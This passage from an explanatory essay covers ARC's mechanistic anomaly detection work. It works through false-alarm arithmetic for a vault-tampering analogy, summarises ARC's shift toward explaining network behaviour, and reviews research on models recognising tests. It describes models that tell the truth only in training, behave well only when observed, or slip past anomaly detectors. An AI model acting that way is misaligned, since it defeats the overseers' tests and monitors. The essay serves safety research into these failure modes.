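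These experiments may be weak evidence about ARC's idea, since none of the detectors compares mechanisms in ARC's sense. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, similarly notes that current interpretability methods show which features of a network are active on an input, while anomaly detection requires knowing which mechanisms are active. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to comparing mechanisms. It uses influence functions to test whether the model relies on the same parameters for a new case as for the trusted cases, and treats the case as anomalous if there is little overlap.

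### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the vault's detector examines a million cases, of which 10 involve tampering. It catches 9 of the 10 and flags 1% of the harmless cases. The harmless cases produce about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real. At four hours each, reviewing the alarms takes about 40,000 hours, or twenty person-years, to find nine cases of tampering.

Catching the tenth theft would hardly change this, since 1 alarm in 1,000 would then be real. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector flagged 0.1% of harmless cases, about 1 alarm in 112 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag only about 9 harmless cases in a million.

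No detector in the quirky-model experiments comes near this on average. If the scores of harmless and tampered cases both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC translates into a rate of catches and false alarms:

| AUROC | Tampering caught if 1% of harmless cases are flagged | Harmless cases flagged if 90% of tampering is caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (2023 result) | 50% | 15% |
| 0.87 (best online detector, Mistral) | 23% | 38% |
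| 0.74 (same detector, Llama) | 8% | 64% |

Under the same assumption, the detector in the vault example needs an AUROC of about 0.995. Some detectors did that well on arithmetic, but an owner would have to know in advance that the vault's problem was like arithmetic.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common tampering is, and a rate of ten in a million may be far too low for a strong planner that keeps the best-looking plans. If 1% of the chosen plans involved tampering, the same detector would raise about 9,000 real alarms and 9,900 false ones. Reviewers would have good reason to take each alarm seriously, but the detector would miss 1,000 thefts.

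### Where ARC's work stands

ARC no longer puts anomaly detection at the centre of its plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written by an ARC researcher in a personal capacity, lists it as an optional ingredient. According to this overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner". Some of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic about it.

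ARC is now concentrating on an earlier step, explaining why a network behaves as it does. It tests an explanation by using it to estimate the network's average behaviour, then compares this with an estimate made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, because an algorithm will read it.

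The best results so far are for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its algorithm sometimes estimates the probability of a rare output to within 30%, even when the output is 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with the same computing power. If that carried over to trained networks, an owner with enough computing power to sample 10,000 cases might be able to estimate a failure rate of one in a million. But training gives a network the structure that ARC needs to explain, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of that type.

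The overview also argues that inspecting a finished model might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could be scrambled this way, a detector that had only the finished weights would fail in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to monitor training and record new structure as it forms. A vault owner who buys a finished predictor would need the developer to have done this monitoring.

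Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as a bet on two claims. He considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he puts less than even odds on gradient descent being able to find explanations about as easily as it finds the phenomena. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete, and expects that if it fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

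If the plan succeeded, the owner might not have to wait for an unfamiliar input to be flagged. Christiano hopes that an explanation of why a model's answers are good in training would predict which changes in input will make them worse. He hopes this would also work for a model that tells the truth only while it believes it is in training.

Christiano has also answered some of Matolcsi's doubts, though not those about false alarms. Matolcsi worried that if ARC treated some facts about a network as brute facts, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns, it would have no good reason not to treat "the model tells the truth" as another. Christiano replied that ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system and to treat only facts about the outside data as given. Another ARC researcher, in an earlier reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, had named false alarms in anomaly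 detection among the objections he took most seriously.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model that recognises tests can behave as its owner hopes during a test and differently afterwards, which makes an unfamiliar situation look familiar to the owner. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the ability to recognise tests, points out that a model may behave better in a test because it is being observed, or worse because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

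*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found the widest gap between tests and real traffic in recent measurements. It measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 engaged in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how somebody will judge the answer instead of about the task. The rate was 0.12% in real traffic and between 0.84% and 76.0% in groups of traditional, handcrafted tests, or 7 to 630 times as high. When the researchers imitated real use more closely, three measures of test awareness all came within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real traffic.

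*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in each of six open-weight models, a linear probe at the best layer could separate test prompts from prompts in real use with an AUROC above 0.7. The models therefore represent the difference in some form, but a score near 0.7 is too low to classify single prompts reliably.

Many developers count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, which is easier to measure than whether it is aware of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned this about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary use, except in tests of attempts to break its safeguards. The report adds that a model that never mentions being tested may still be aware of it.

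Realistic tests should help the umbrella owner, who can draw them from ordinary nights. The tests that matter most for the diamond are harder to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI systems. A model with this information can reasonably infer from the task alone that it may be in a test, however realistic the surroundings. In the vault, 200 staged thefts in one month would be suspicious for the same reason.

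Test awareness also causes trouble for an anomaly detector whose trusted cases are all tests. If the predictor's internal state records "this is a test" on every trusted night, every real night breaks the explanation, much as the year 2024 did. The owner could train the detector to ignore that feature, but it might then miss a predictor that behaves well only in tests, since such a predictor would rely on the same feature. Adding real nights to the trusted set avoids this trade-off, provided the jeweller can establish that nothing went wrong on them.
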